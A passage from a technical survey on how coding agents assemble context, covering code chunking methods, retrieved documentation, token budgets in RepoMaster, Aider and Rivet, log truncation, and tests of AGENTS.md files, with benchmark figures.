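Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared this method with fixed-size chunks. On RepoEval, a test of code completion, the share of relevant code found in the top five results rose by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points with the three main retrieval models. On the 300 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Lite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's largest gain was eight tasks, from 14.0% solved to 16.7%.

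The full SWE-bench results are less consistent. In ten comparisons, covering five retrieval models and two language models, syntax-based chunks did better in seven and worse in three, by as much as 3.4 points. The gain is probably real for code completion, but it is too small to be sure of for bug fixing.

Wu and colleagues then tested the idea more broadly, using 864 combinations of four ways of splitting Python code, four retrieval methods, five language models and nine settings for chunk size and context length. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows how often the models' completions exactly matched the original code.

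| How the code was split | RepoEval, library and function calls | RepoEval, single lines | CrossCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 34.1% | 43.8% | 9.1% |
| One chunk per function | 42.3% | 51.3% | 24.2% |
| Declarations without method bodies | 45.9% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| cAST | 45.9% | 56.5% | 28.2% |
| Overlapping windows | 46.2% | 56.9% | 28.4% |

Retrieval helped in every case, but the simplest method of splitting was at least as good as the most careful one. The 15-line overlap between windows probably offset much of the harm from bad boundaries. Using one chunk per function clearly did worst. A likely reason is that it discards everything outside functions, including class headers and field definitions. Declaration chunks, which keep those but leave out method bodies, did better.

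Changing the chunk size from 1,000 to 3,000 characters made little difference, moving the results by at most 1.9 points in no consistent direction. Raising the amount of retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens improved them by as much as 4.2 points. If the same holds for manuals, RepoMaster would gain more from keeping additional chunks than from adjusting its 1,000-token chunk length.

Overlapping windows are a reasonable default for code, and they need no parser. Splitting code with a syntax tree is still useful because chunks with exact boundaries are easier to label and update. A program that does this needs a fallback for files it can't parse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fixed windows with a flag that records the parsing failure.

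### Whether retrieved documentation improves the code

Chen and colleagues tested whether finding the right passage helps a model write better code. They used 1,017 functions from the data analysis and machine learning libraries Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, and 139 from the much more popular pandas. For each function, they took a code example from its documentation, removed the line that called the function, and asked a model to fill the gap. The model saw the preceding code and the expected output. A completion passed if it produced that output when run.

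The table averages four models: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

| Library | No documentation | Top five documents from BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% |
| pandas | 56% | 80% |

These gains are very large, but the documents in this test included the example that contained the missing line, so in many cases the model only had to find the answer and copy it. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples, the larger Qwen model's pass rate on the four less common libraries fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Part of that fall came from worse retrieval, because the model still passed 56–84% when it received the right document without its example.

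A fairer test used 133 Ivy functions whose documentation had a second example. The models received the right document, but its example differed from the task. The larger Qwen model still improved from 56% to 83%, and GPT-4o-mini from 44% to 79%. Documentation therefore helped substantially even when it didn't contain the answer, though this test involved no retrieval errors.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem in *GitChameleon 2.0*: a model may know a library but write code for the wrong version of it. For instance, GPT-4o-mini used the parameter `bw` in a chart for seaborn 0.13.0, where `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` had replaced it. The benchmark has 328 such problems from 26 Python libraries. The researchers gave each model the three best matches from 536 documents. Separately, they let models revise a failed answer after seeing the error from one visible test.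 Hidden tests determined the final score in both cases.

| Model | No help | Documentation | Error from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation added 6 to 10 points, although the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Running the code helped more with every model in the table. Agents can usually run code already, so adding documentation may help them less than these figures suggest. Misra and colleagues didn't report results for documentation and running the code together in this comparison.

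### Why the right page may not be enough

Documentation ought to matter most for private libraries, which a model has never seen. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two recent libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins for private ones. They skipped retrieval and gave each model the signatures and descriptions of exactly the functions it needed. On the 187 numba-cuda tasks, DeepSeek-V3 improved only from 30.0% to 39.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 35.9% to 44.2%.

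Models can misuse a function even when its documentation is in the prompt. In one ndonnx task, the prompt included the requirement that at least one input to `multiply` be an ndonnx array. It also included the conversion function, but the model called `multiply` without first using that function. In another task, the model gave `where` one argument, although the signature listed three. *Learning from Execution* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested stayed below 60% on private-library tasks, even with all the necessary documentation.

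Missing examples may explain this result. Zhang, Li and colleagues supplied only signatures and descriptions, while the documents that helped so much in Chen and colleagues' main test showed working code. The models in both studies are also fairly old, and an agent that ran its code would see the error from `multiply` and could try to correct it. Still, the result suggests that search isn't to blame for every failure. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that keeps only import lines and short usage examples from each documentation page. That seems like a good way to save space, but it could remove warnings, which authors usually write as prose.

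Retrieved documentation can also make the result worse. For about 4% of all tasks in Chen and colleagues' main test, the larger Qwen model succeeded without the retrieved documents but failed with them. Sometimes it chose the wrong function from the search results. For example, when a task needed `starts_with`, the search also returned `ends_with`, and the model used that.

An example that is similar to the task but not identical can mislead a model too. In one Ivy task, the correct setting was `SAME`, but the only example used `VALID`, and the model copied `VALID`. Adding four more examples, two with each setting, fixed the error. In the 133-function test, the smaller Qwen model passed 66% with the mismatched example and 78% without it. Chunks should therefore keep several varied examples together where the documentation has them, and a single example calls for more caution.

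*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* found that adding function signatures to prompts that already named the library version had almost no effect. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by at most 1.03 percentage points and fell slightly for some models. The queries were poorly matched, and the signatures could also conflict with what a model had learned from another version of the library.

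How much retrieval helps also depends on what the model can already see. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), models wrote whole classes with retrieved code examples in their context. The examples significantly improved results for five of seven models when the class had incomplete docstrings, but for none of them when the docstrings were complete.

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, found a similar limit for descriptions of a repository's own files. When the agent couldn't see the source file, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 0.08 to 0.71. When the agent could see the file, the description didn't help, and longer documentation sometimes did slight harm. Descriptions still helped when they contained information missing from the code. In one small program, access rules were supposed to apply in order of priority, but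 only the description included this requirement. A weak model asked to add a feature that followed this order failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it.

An agent should retrieve documentation when it lacks a specific piece of information, rather than before every edit. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) mentions an earlier system, DAG++, that works roughly this way. DAG++ decides whether to fetch documentation by checking whether the function the model is trying to call exists and how confident the model is. For a coding agent, a failed call or an unknown option would be an even simpler signal.

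### When several chunks describe the same thing

Even a good ranking can fill the context with chunks that repeat each other. Suppose the options list, the tutorial and the release notes in the photo manual all discuss `--scale`. Their chunks may take three of the four places and crowd out the chunk on file formats, which the agent also needs. Removing identical chunks doesn't help, because each describes the option in different words.

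*VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in code, where a search can return a function's signature, its body and a call to it as separate results. It used 16,490 Java and Python tasks from RepoBench, a code completion test that labels which code from other files each task requires. The search returned five results, and the context could hold 4,096 tokens. A task counted as a success only if the context contained all of the required code.

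VITAL-RAG changes two things. First, it groups results from the same function or class and gives each group one place. Second, it gives only four of the five places to the highest-ranking groups and reserves the fifth for another function or class from one of their files that shares a name with the task. If there is none, the next group in the ranking gets the fifth place.

Second, it changes which part of each function or class the model sees. Each entry starts with a line giving the file path, name and signature, followed by the code around the part that matches the query. The whole entry is limited to 1,024 tokens.

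| Method | Required code among the five results | Required code complete in the context | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result separate | 46.6% | 25.1% | 3,254 |
| Grouped | 64.2% | 39.6% | 2,720 |
| Grouped and centered on the query | 64.2% | 63.7% | 1,751 |

Grouping raised recall within the token limit from 25.1% to 39.6%, because the five results now covered an average of 4.4 different functions and classes instead of 2.9. The study's main result, a rise from 39.59% to 63.67%, came from the second change alone, since both versions used the same five results. Deleting exact duplicates improved recall by only 0.02 points.

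Without the second change, recall was only 40.9% even with a context of 8,192 tokens, which is enough for five entries of 1,024 tokens each. The grouped version had therefore lost most of the missing code by cutting long functions and classes in the wrong place, rather than by running out of room overall.

Better recall of the required code is a clear improvement, but its effect on finished programs is less certain. Lu and colleagues tested three language models on 355 tasks from RepoExec, where a model writes a function and the project's tests check it. Of the 1,065 attempts, 515 passed with VITAL-RAG, compared with 455 for the best of three competing methods, which the researchers had recreated in a common setup. But the 515 includes an optional final step that writes two programs and chooses between them. The study's figures imply that 467 would have passed without that step, only 12 more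 than with the best competing method.

Both changes would be easy to try on documentation. A program could group chunks by the option or function they describe, give each group one of the four places, and show the text around the match. For the photo manual, if the passage about `--scale` still included its warning, that would leave three places for other subjects.

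## Assembling the starting context within a token budget

An agent can look up documentation while it works, but it needs some context to start from. RepoMaster gives it an overview of the repository and some of the code. This starting context has one token budget, so a longer README or another key class leaves less room for the rest.

### RepoMaster's four blocks

The starting context begins with the complete README, in which the developers explain what the software does and how to run it. The second block contains one-line summaries of the 20 highest-ranked modules, to help the agent decide which files to open. The third is the source code of the ten key classes, with the exact names and arguments the agent needs to call them. The last block lists the paths of other high-ranked modules. The agent can learn little about a file from its path, but a path takes up only a few tokens, and the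 agent can open the file if the name looks relevant.

Wang and colleagues show an example for a task that asks the agent to remove the scratches from an old photo. The repository is Microsoft's Bringing Old Photos Back to Life.

| Block | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| README | Requirements, installation steps, and commands for photos with and without scratches |
| Module summaries | One line each on eight modules, including `run.py` (the main entry point) and `GUI.py` (the graphical interface) |
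| Key classes | `Predictor` and `Pix2PixHDModel`, with one method signature each |
| Other paths | 14 files, including training scripts and option settings |

The README alone is almost enough to solve the task. It contains the command for restoring a photo and the `--with_scratch` option for scratched photos. The other blocks mostly confirm this. The summaries identify `run.py` as the main entry point, and `Predictor` has a `with_scratch` argument that is off by default.

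The agent still spent most of its effort on missing model files and libraries. The README in its context covered the model files and one of the libraries, but the agent followed those instructions only after the script had failed.

The four blocks in the example also leave out `Global/detection.py`, the script that looks for scratches, which first appears in the published log in an error message. It is missing possibly because `run.py` starts it as a separate command instead of importing it, so the import graph would have no arrow to it. The summaries also name `mapping_model.py` and `networks.py` without their folders, so the agent would have to search for them. Wang and colleagues may have shortened the lists for publication. Searching the entry point for the names of other scripts would probably find the missing script, and writing full paths would save the agent the search for the other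 two files.

### When the blocks don't fit

Suppose a repository has a README of 2,500 tokens and 100 other modules worth listing:

| Block | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| README | | 2,500 |
| Module summaries | 20 × 25 | 500 |
| Key classes | 10 × 400 | 4,000 |
| Other paths | 100 × 12 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 8,200 |

With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the same as RepoMaster's limit for one interaction, this is 200 tokens too long. Wang and colleagues don't say which block RepoMaster would cut first. There are several ways to save 200 tokens:

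| Change | Tokens saved | New total | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write each folder name once in the list of paths | 440 | 7,760 | Nothing |
| Remove the README's license and training sections | 500 | 7,700 | Probably nothing for this task |
| Remove the 17 lowest-ranked paths | 204 | 7,996 | The names of 17 minor files |
| Show one class as signatures with docstrings | 325 | 7,875 | The bodies of its methods |
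| Remove one class | 400 | 7,800 | All its code |
| Remove eight summaries | 200 | 8,000 | The descriptions of eight important modules |

The first row assumes that folder names take up five tokens of each path and that the files are in ten folders, which take six tokens each to list once. The figure for signatures uses the ratio Sam-Bodden measured, a little under a fifth of the full source.

Grouping the paths is the obvious first step because it loses no information. Removing a few paths also does little harm, since the agent can list a folder at any time. Removing summaries is the least worthwhile cut, because eight of them take up only half as much room as one class. Editing the README saves the most room, but a program has to judge which sections matter. In the photo example, a program that kept only the usage commands would have removed the installation steps that the agent later needed.

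If the 8,000-token prompt must also hold the user's request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions, and these take 1,500 tokens, 6,500 remain for the four blocks. Grouping the paths and showing the four lowest-ranked classes as signatures would bring the blocks' total down to 6,460.

With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the README fills 63% of the starting context. Signatures for all ten classes take about 750 tokens and the summaries another 500, which leaves room for 20 paths. A README twice as long wouldn't fit. If the README exceeds some limit, perhaps a third of the budget, a program should keep only its introduction, installation and usage sections and let the agent retrieve the rest in chunks.

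### Aider's search for a map that fits

Aider has an easier problem because its repository map is a single ranked list of definitions, so it only has to choose how many to include. It builds maps of different lengths and counts the tokens in each, because definitions can share lines and adding up their separate lengths would overcount. For instance, if two methods belong to the same class, the file name and class header appear only once.

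The specification for repo-mapper describes how Aider searches for a map close to the token budget. The first attempt includes one definition for every 25 tokens in the budget, or 40 for the default budget of 1,024 tokens. If that map is too short, Aider tries a number halfway between 41 and the length of the whole list, then keeps halving the remaining range. It stops as soon as a map comes within 15% of the budget, above or below. If no map comes that close, it uses the longest one it found that fits.

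Here is the search for a repository with 1,000 definitions, assuming for simplicity that each takes 15 tokens:

| Attempt | Definitions | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 600 | Too short |
| 2 | 520 | 7,800 | Too long |
| 3 | 280 | 4,200 | Too long |
| 4 | 160 | 2,400 | Too long |
| 5 | 100 | 1,500 | Too long |
| 6 | 70 | 1,050 | Accepted |

The accepted map is 26 tokens over the budget. Aider would have accepted anything from 871 to 1,177 tokens, so the result is only roughly the largest map that fits. Someone with a hard limit of 1,024 tokens would need to set the budget to about 890. For maps of 200 lines or more, Aider saves time by estimating the token count from a sample of the lines, which adds a small error.

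This method is quick and simple, but it includes either all of a definition's usual lines or none, depending on whether they fit.

### Shortening code before dropping it

*Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less abrupt method. It builds a separate context for each task of writing a function in an existing repository. It works in three stages and makes no calls to a language model.

Rivet first picks six files where the task probably belongs. It ranks every file by keywords, giving more weight to matches in the file's path or in the names it defines. It also ranks the files with latent semantic analysis, which treats words as related if they often occur in the same files. A third ranking comes from PageRank on the import graph, with most restarts going to files that rank high in the other two. Rivet scores each file by adding up 1/(60 + rank) across the three rankings, then adds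 0.05 if the file matches a name or path in the task. A file ranked first in all three gets only 3/61, or about 0.049, before this bonus, so every file with such a match comes ahead of every file without one.

Next, Rivet follows links from the code in those six files to collect up to 12 pieces of code that they depend on, 10 that call them and 10 relevant parts of configuration files. A second PageRank scores each piece by how closely it connects to the six files. Links through imports count most and links to configuration count least.

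The last stage, Budget Shaping, fits all this into the budget. Code from the six files and its direct dependencies have the highest priority, followed by callers and indirect dependencies, and then configuration. Each piece can appear in full, as a signature or as a compact summary, and Rivet moves to a shorter form before it drops anything. It tries to keep at least the signature of every high-priority piece. Since no language model writes them, the summaries are probably closer to extracts than to the sentences RepoMaster's model produces.

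Each kind of code also has its own limit. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the limits are 1,400 for the code around the target, 420 for dependencies, 240 for callers and 140 for configuration. Suppose the task depends on four helper functions of 180 tokens each, and each signature takes 30 tokens. Only two whole functions fit into 420 tokens, but the program can use the remaining 60 for the signatures of the other two, which show the model how to call them.

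Pan and colleagues give an example from cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The task is to write `get_user_config`, which must choose between several sources of settings in a fixed order. Rivet found the right file and followed a link from it to `get_config`, a helper that isn't in the task description. It also found the default settings, a caller and the project's configuration files, and shortened the last two to make room. The model then called the helper and returned a copy of the defaults. It made mistakes when given contexts from other methods, such as returning the shared defaults instead of a copy, which would let a later change to one user's settings alter everyone's.

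### How well Rivet worked

Pan and colleagues compared Rivet with eight other methods on 1,825 tasks from DevEval and 355 from RepoExec. In both benchmarks, the project's tests check a function that the model has written. The table shows the average pass rate of four models with a budget of 4,000 tokens:

| Context | DevEval | RepoExec |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved code, rewritten as a summary by a language model | 34.1% | 35.4% |
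| Code around the correct location | 45.4% | 37.4% |
| Retrieved code | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of the eight other methods for each model | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| Rivet without Budget Shaping | 58.8% | 44.5% |
| Rivet | 60.6% | 48.4% |

Rivet scored highest with all four models on both benchmarks, and did so again with 8,000 tokens. Even with 4,000 tokens, it averaged 54.5% over the two benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for the best other methods with 8,000.

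Budget Shaping added 1.9 points on DevEval and 3.9 on RepoExec. Without it, Rivet would have had no lead on RepoExec at this budget. The version without Budget Shaping also lacked the priority groups, so some of the gain may come from better ordering rather than the shorter forms. The gain on RepoExec ranged from 1.1 to 8.5 points, depending on the model.

Replacing all the retrieved code with a summary lowered the DevEval score by 18 points compared with leaving the code unchanged. This supports using summaries only as a last resort for code the model has to work with. It provides little evidence for or against one-line overviews, which have a different purpose.

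The first two stages appear to matter far more than Budget Shaping. Replacing the first with an ordinary similarity search lowered results by 21.7 points on average, and removing the second lowered them by 16.8. These figures probably overstate the two stages' importance, because both reduced versions did worse than plain retrieval, which is simpler than either. The fixed limits may have left much of the budget unused when there was little linked code.

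The task descriptions in the experiment often name the function to write, so Rivet ranked the correct file first in 90% of DevEval tasks and 99% of RepoExec tasks. This limits what the experiment shows about coding agents in general, because a bug report that describes only a symptom would be much harder to match to the correct file.

The agents also seem to have done very little searching. GPT-5-mini with Rivet passed 64.9% of DevEval tasks for $2.08 in total, while the larger GPT-5 without Rivet passed 58.9% for $7.79. Even the higher total is less than half a cent for each of the 1,825 tasks, which pays for hardly any exploration. An agent that had searched the repository properly might have found the same helpers itself.

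### Keeping both ends of a log

Even when the starting context fits the budget, command output can later make the conversation too long. RepoMaster shortens long logs by discarding the middle and keeping the beginning, which usually shows which command ran, and the end, which usually shows the error that stopped it. It does this only when a log exceeds 8,000 tokens, the same limit it uses for long documents.

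For a test run that prints 30,000 tokens, a program might keep the first 500 and the last 1,500. This preserves the error message when a Python script crashes, because Python prints it last, but can lose the message when a script continues after an error. In the photo task, the script twice reported that all processing was done, though it had produced no picture. After the second time, the agent ran the steps separately and found that some libraries were missing. Those errors may have been in a part of the log that RepoMaster had cut, but the published log is too condensed to tell.

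A safer version would also keep lines from the middle that contain words such as "error" or "not found". It would mark each gap with the number of missing lines and save the full log to a file for the agent to search.

### RepoMaster's results from mid-2025

Wang and colleagues tested RepoMaster in mid-2025 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all of which are now old models. The main test was GitTaskBench, a benchmark created by largely the same group. Its repositories average 204 files and 449,000 tokens (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *GitTaskBench*, 2025). A task passes only if the result is good enough to use. A cleaned-up speech recording, for example, has to reach set levels of sound quality.

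The table compares RepoMaster with two general coding agents, showing the share of the 54 tasks each passed and the average tokens per task:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | RepoMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.19% (276,000) | 14.82% (765,000) | 40.74% (250,000) |
| Claude 3.5 | 22.23% (456,000) | 40.74% (2,883,000) | 62.96% (154,000) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.04% (414,000) | 26.85% (4,750,000) | 44.44% (255,000) |

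With Claude 3.5, RepoMaster passed 34 of 54 tasks while OpenHands passed 22, and RepoMaster used 95% fewer tokens. The 12-task lead is unlikely to be luck, especially since RepoMaster also led by a wide margin with the other two models.

The size of that lead depends on which figure for OpenHands is right. An appendix to the June 2025 preprint gives 24.07%, or 13 tasks, with Claude 3.5, and the preprint's abstract uses the same figure. In the abstract of the final version, Wang and colleagues use 40.7% and don't explain the difference. The 40.7% matches the figure from Ni and colleagues, so 12 tasks is the better estimate of the lead.

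The low token use suggests that RepoMaster's runs were short. If every call carried 8,000 tokens, 154,000 tokens would be enough for only 19 calls. In one published example, a 3D human pose estimation task, RepoMaster succeeded in fewer than 20 attempts, while OpenHands failed after about 140. RepoMaster therefore probably saved tokens mainly by finishing sooner and, to a lesser extent, by using shorter prompts.

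GitTaskBench may also make the README block look more useful than it normally is. Ni and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task by following the instructions, and they copied important instructions from other websites into the README. All the agents could read these improved files, but only RepoMaster was certain to have them in its context from the start.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on 22 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and each agent had to adapt an existing repository. With Claude 3.5, RepoMaster produced a valid entry in 21 competitions, compared with 10 for OpenHands and 11 for SWE-agent. Six of RepoMaster's entries were good enough for a medal, while the other two agents had one each.

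These comparisons test whole systems, which differ in their tools, instructions and handling of logs as well as in their starting contexts. Aider's result shows how much these other differences can matter. Aider starts with a ranked map of the code, yet it passed only 7 of the 54 GitTaskBench tasks with Claude 3.5. It used about 7,500 input tokens per task, so it can hardly have explored at all. The test is harsh for a tool meant to work alongside a person, but the result suggests that a good map is of little use to an agent that stops after a step or two.

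### What happened when parts were removed

To find out which parts of RepoMaster mattered, Wang and colleagues removed three of them, first one at a time and then all together. They used GPT-4o and the same 54 tasks:

| Version | Tasks passed | Change | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 | | 250,000 |
| Without structural analysis | 21 | −1 | 274,000 |
| Without exploration tools | 19 | −3 | 284,000 |
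| Without information selection | 21 | −1 | 265,000 |
| Without all three | 13 | −9 | 112,000 |

Structural analysis includes the graphs and the ranking. The exploration tools let the agent view parts of the code, follow dependencies and search. Information selection shortens code, documents and logs.

The drop of 1.86 percentage points without structural analysis is a single task and could easily be luck, and the loss of three tasks without the exploration tools could also be chance. The loss of nine is probably real, though not certain with so few tasks.

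Removing the parts one at a time lost five tasks in total, while removing them all at once lost nine. If this difference is real, the parts can partly make up for each other. An agent can explore when it has no overview, or rely on the overview when it has no special tools for exploring. Without those tools, the agent passed 19 tasks with structural analysis and information selection, and 13 without them. Those two parts may therefore help an agent that explores poorly pass about six more tasks, but help one that explores well much less.

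The three parts don't explain RepoMaster's whole lead. In the last row, it still passed 13 tasks with GPT-4o without them, compared with 8 for OpenHands. So five of the 14 tasks in its lead must come from something else, such as its instructions or the way it runs code.

None of this shows whether module summaries or key classes help. Wang and colleagues never removed either one separately, and they don't say what the starting context contained after they removed structural analysis. Some of the exploration tools use the same graphs, so removing structural analysis may have weakened those tools too. The benchmark is far too small to measure effects of this size. If two versions of the system had different outcomes on one task in five, reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points between them would take roughly 4,000 tasks.

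There is also a limit to how much describing the code could help on these tasks. The March 2026 version of *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) attributes over half of the failures to steps such as setting up the environment and installing the right libraries. The README may help with those, but a summary of `networks.py` or the source of `Pix2PixHDModel` won't.

No one appears to have published a test of RepoMaster with newer models. The closest later work is *EnvX* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that writes a list of setup tasks from the README and other guides, then works through it. EnvX passed 28 of the 54 tasks with Claude 3.7 and 18 with GPT-4o. Both totals are lower than RepoMaster's best with Claude 3.5 (34) and its result with GPT-4o (22). The comparison is loose because the benchmark's scoring scripts didn't work directly with EnvX, so its developers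 checked the outputs in their own way. They also left RepoMaster out of their results table. OpenHands rose from 22 tasks with Claude 3.5 to 26 with Claude 3.7, so a better model had already closed part of its gap with RepoMaster by the summer of 2025.

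## Loading an overview at the start or letting the agent search

RepoMaster prepares an overview of the repository before every task. Most coding agents start with little more than the user's request, standing instructions and search tools, and find the code themselves. In the online shop, such an agent might search for "discount", open `promotions.py` and then look for the code that imports it. An agent with an overview could open `promotions.py` immediately if the overview mentions it.

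### What an overview has to save

The agent resends the overview to the model with every call, so the overview has to save some searching to recover its cost. The earlier example was a run with a first prompt of 20,000 tokens and 50 calls that each add 2,000. The table shows how that run changes when an 8,000-token overview lets the agent skip some of those calls. The costs assume $10 per million input tokens and the best-case discount for cached prompts.

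| Starting context | Calls | Tokens sent | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overview | 50 | 3.45 million | $4.51 |
| Overview, no calls saved | 50 | 3.85 million | $4.98 |
| Overview, two calls saved | 48 | 3.60 million | $4.70 |
| Overview, four calls saved | 46 | 3.36 million | $4.42 |

This overview has to save about four calls to break even. One of 1,000 tokens would only have to save one.

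Searching has its own drawbacks. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends that agents fetch most of their context while they work, but notes that this is slower than using prepared data and that a poorly guided agent can waste context on dead ends. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, report that agents in two commercial products, Windsurf and Devin, often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context. They trained two models just for searching code, which they say match leading coding models at retrieval in about a tenth of the time.

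### What current agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines the two policies. It loads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of notes and instructions about the project, at the start of a session, then finds code by matching file names and searching text. Anthropic argues that searching this way avoids the problem of outdated indexes.

The other agents in the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues mostly work the same way. Six of the eleven search code with ripgrep, a fast program for finding text in files, and eight load Markdown files such as `AGENTS.md` automatically. None searches code with embeddings, although OpenClaw uses them by default to search past conversations.

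Several of these agents also load instructions in stages. In Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, a folder can have its own `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads only when it reads a file in that folder or a subfolder. The shop's payment folder could therefore have a page of notes that takes up no context while the agent works on the product catalogue. This seems a sensible way to keep the starting context short in a large repository.

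Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, does build an index. According to Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, the editor splits the code into functions, classes and other logical blocks, embeds each one, and updates the index every five minutes. The agent uses text search when the user names a symbol and embeddings when the user describes a behavior. For a broad question, it can pass the search to a subagent, a second agent with its own context that returns only the relevant findings.

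An index like Cursor's has to be built in advance, but it adds nothing to the starting context because the agent queries it only when it needs something. So developers have to decide separately what to compute before the task and what to include in the starting context.

### Text search or a prebuilt index

Barbaste and colleagues give several reasons why coding agents may do without embeddings. Code is full of exact names, paths and types that a text search or a parser can follow. It also changes constantly, so an index soon goes out of date, and every programming environment already has good search tools. A vector database, which stores embeddings, would be one more thing to maintain. *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026) cites Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that early versions of Claude Code used a local vector database, but that repeated text searches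 turned out to be simpler and worked better.

The case for an index is that agents can search it by meaning and reuse it. Rogut gives the example of asking how a codebase filters metadata. Searching and reading files took about 6,300 tokens, while the chunks from an index came to 424. Another agent with the same question would have to repeat the text searches but could reuse the index. Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells the vector database that Cursor uses, so this single example, likely chosen to favor an index, is weak evidence.

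Cursor reports that adding embeddings to text search made answers to questions about code 12.5% more accurate, with the largest gains in projects of at least 1,000 files. The effect on users was much smaller. Rogut cites a Cursor experiment in which 2.6% more of the agent's code stayed in projects of that size when the index was available. Many requests don't benefit from an index, so the average may understate the gain on those that do.

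An independent comparison appears to strongly favor the index. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested four models on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. One agent searched an embedding index and could also read files. The other planned the work and sent a subagent to search the files with text commands. The agent with the index answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for the other, and each correct answer cost less than half as much.

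Much of that 19-point gap comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which did 49.6 points better with the index. The other three gained between 5.6 and 10.6 points. The experiment also tested delegation as much as text search. Of the failures with a subagent, 41.8% happened when the two agents passed work between them, and these usually ended in a confident wrong answer. An agent that ran its own text searches would have avoided those failures, but it would also have filled its context with search results.

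The index's lead shrank as repositories got larger, which is the opposite of what Cursor reports. Text search may catch up when a project has more distinctive names to search for, but neither source tests this. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also cite the SWE-Explore benchmark, in which agents that explored the repository were better than classical retrieval at finding the lines to change. The index may therefore be more useful for answering questions than for fixing bugs.

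Rogut tested Claude Code with shorter reads and an embedding search on 50 tasks for which people had marked the code an agent should inspect. About 65% of the files that ordinary Claude Code read were marked. Limiting each read to 50 lines raised this to roughly 80%, and adding an embedding search raised it to 87%. But ordinary Claude Code found the largest share of the marked files because it read more widely.

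In Rogut's breakdown of the tasks, embeddings helped when several files did related things in different words. Text search helped when an early result gave the agent a good name to trace through the imports. An index is probably worth having in a large project that many people ask questions about.

### Testing AGENTS.md files

The files that agents load at the start are the closest thing in common use to a prepared overview. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, but none of its projects has such a file, so they also built 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written one.

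The new projects averaged 3,337 files, and the developers' context files averaged 641 words. A language model wrote the task descriptions and extra tests based on past changes to the projects, and the researchers reviewed its output.

They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted the tasks without a context file and with one that it had written itself, using the command its makers recommend. On the new tasks, each also worked with the developers' file. The table averages the four agents:

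| Tasks | Context file | Change in success | *p*-value | Extra steps | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Written by the model | −0.5 points | 0.87 | 2.5 | 20% |
| New tasks | Written by the model | −2 points | 0.37 | 3.9 | 23% |
| New tasks | Written by developers | +2.4 points | 0.21 | 3.3 | 19% |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of the three changes in success is significant. The gain from developers' files is about 13 successes in 552 runs.

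Developers' files beat model-written ones (*p* = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the result wouldn't pass the usual threshold after correcting for that. The difference is still plausible because a model writes its file from the repository, which the agent can read anyway, while developers may add things that aren't in the code.

The rise in cost is much more certain. GPT-5.2 accounts for a large part of the average increase, because its cost on the new tasks rose 50% with a model-written file, from 38 to 57 cents per task. Costs for the other three agents rose 11% to 16%.

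Having a stronger model write the files didn't solve the problem. When the two weaker agents received files written by GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, their success rate rose by 2 points on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3 on the new tasks. Neither the prompt used to generate the file nor the file's length made a consistent difference.

### Why the instructions worked and the overviews didn't

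Eight of the 12 developer-written context files contained an overview of the code, as did at least 95% of the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 wrote. To see whether the overviews helped, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first opened or edited a gold file. The context files didn't meaningfully reduce that number for any agent.

For GPT-5.1 mini, they increased it. The agent ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its context. A note at the top saying that this is the full file might prevent some of that.

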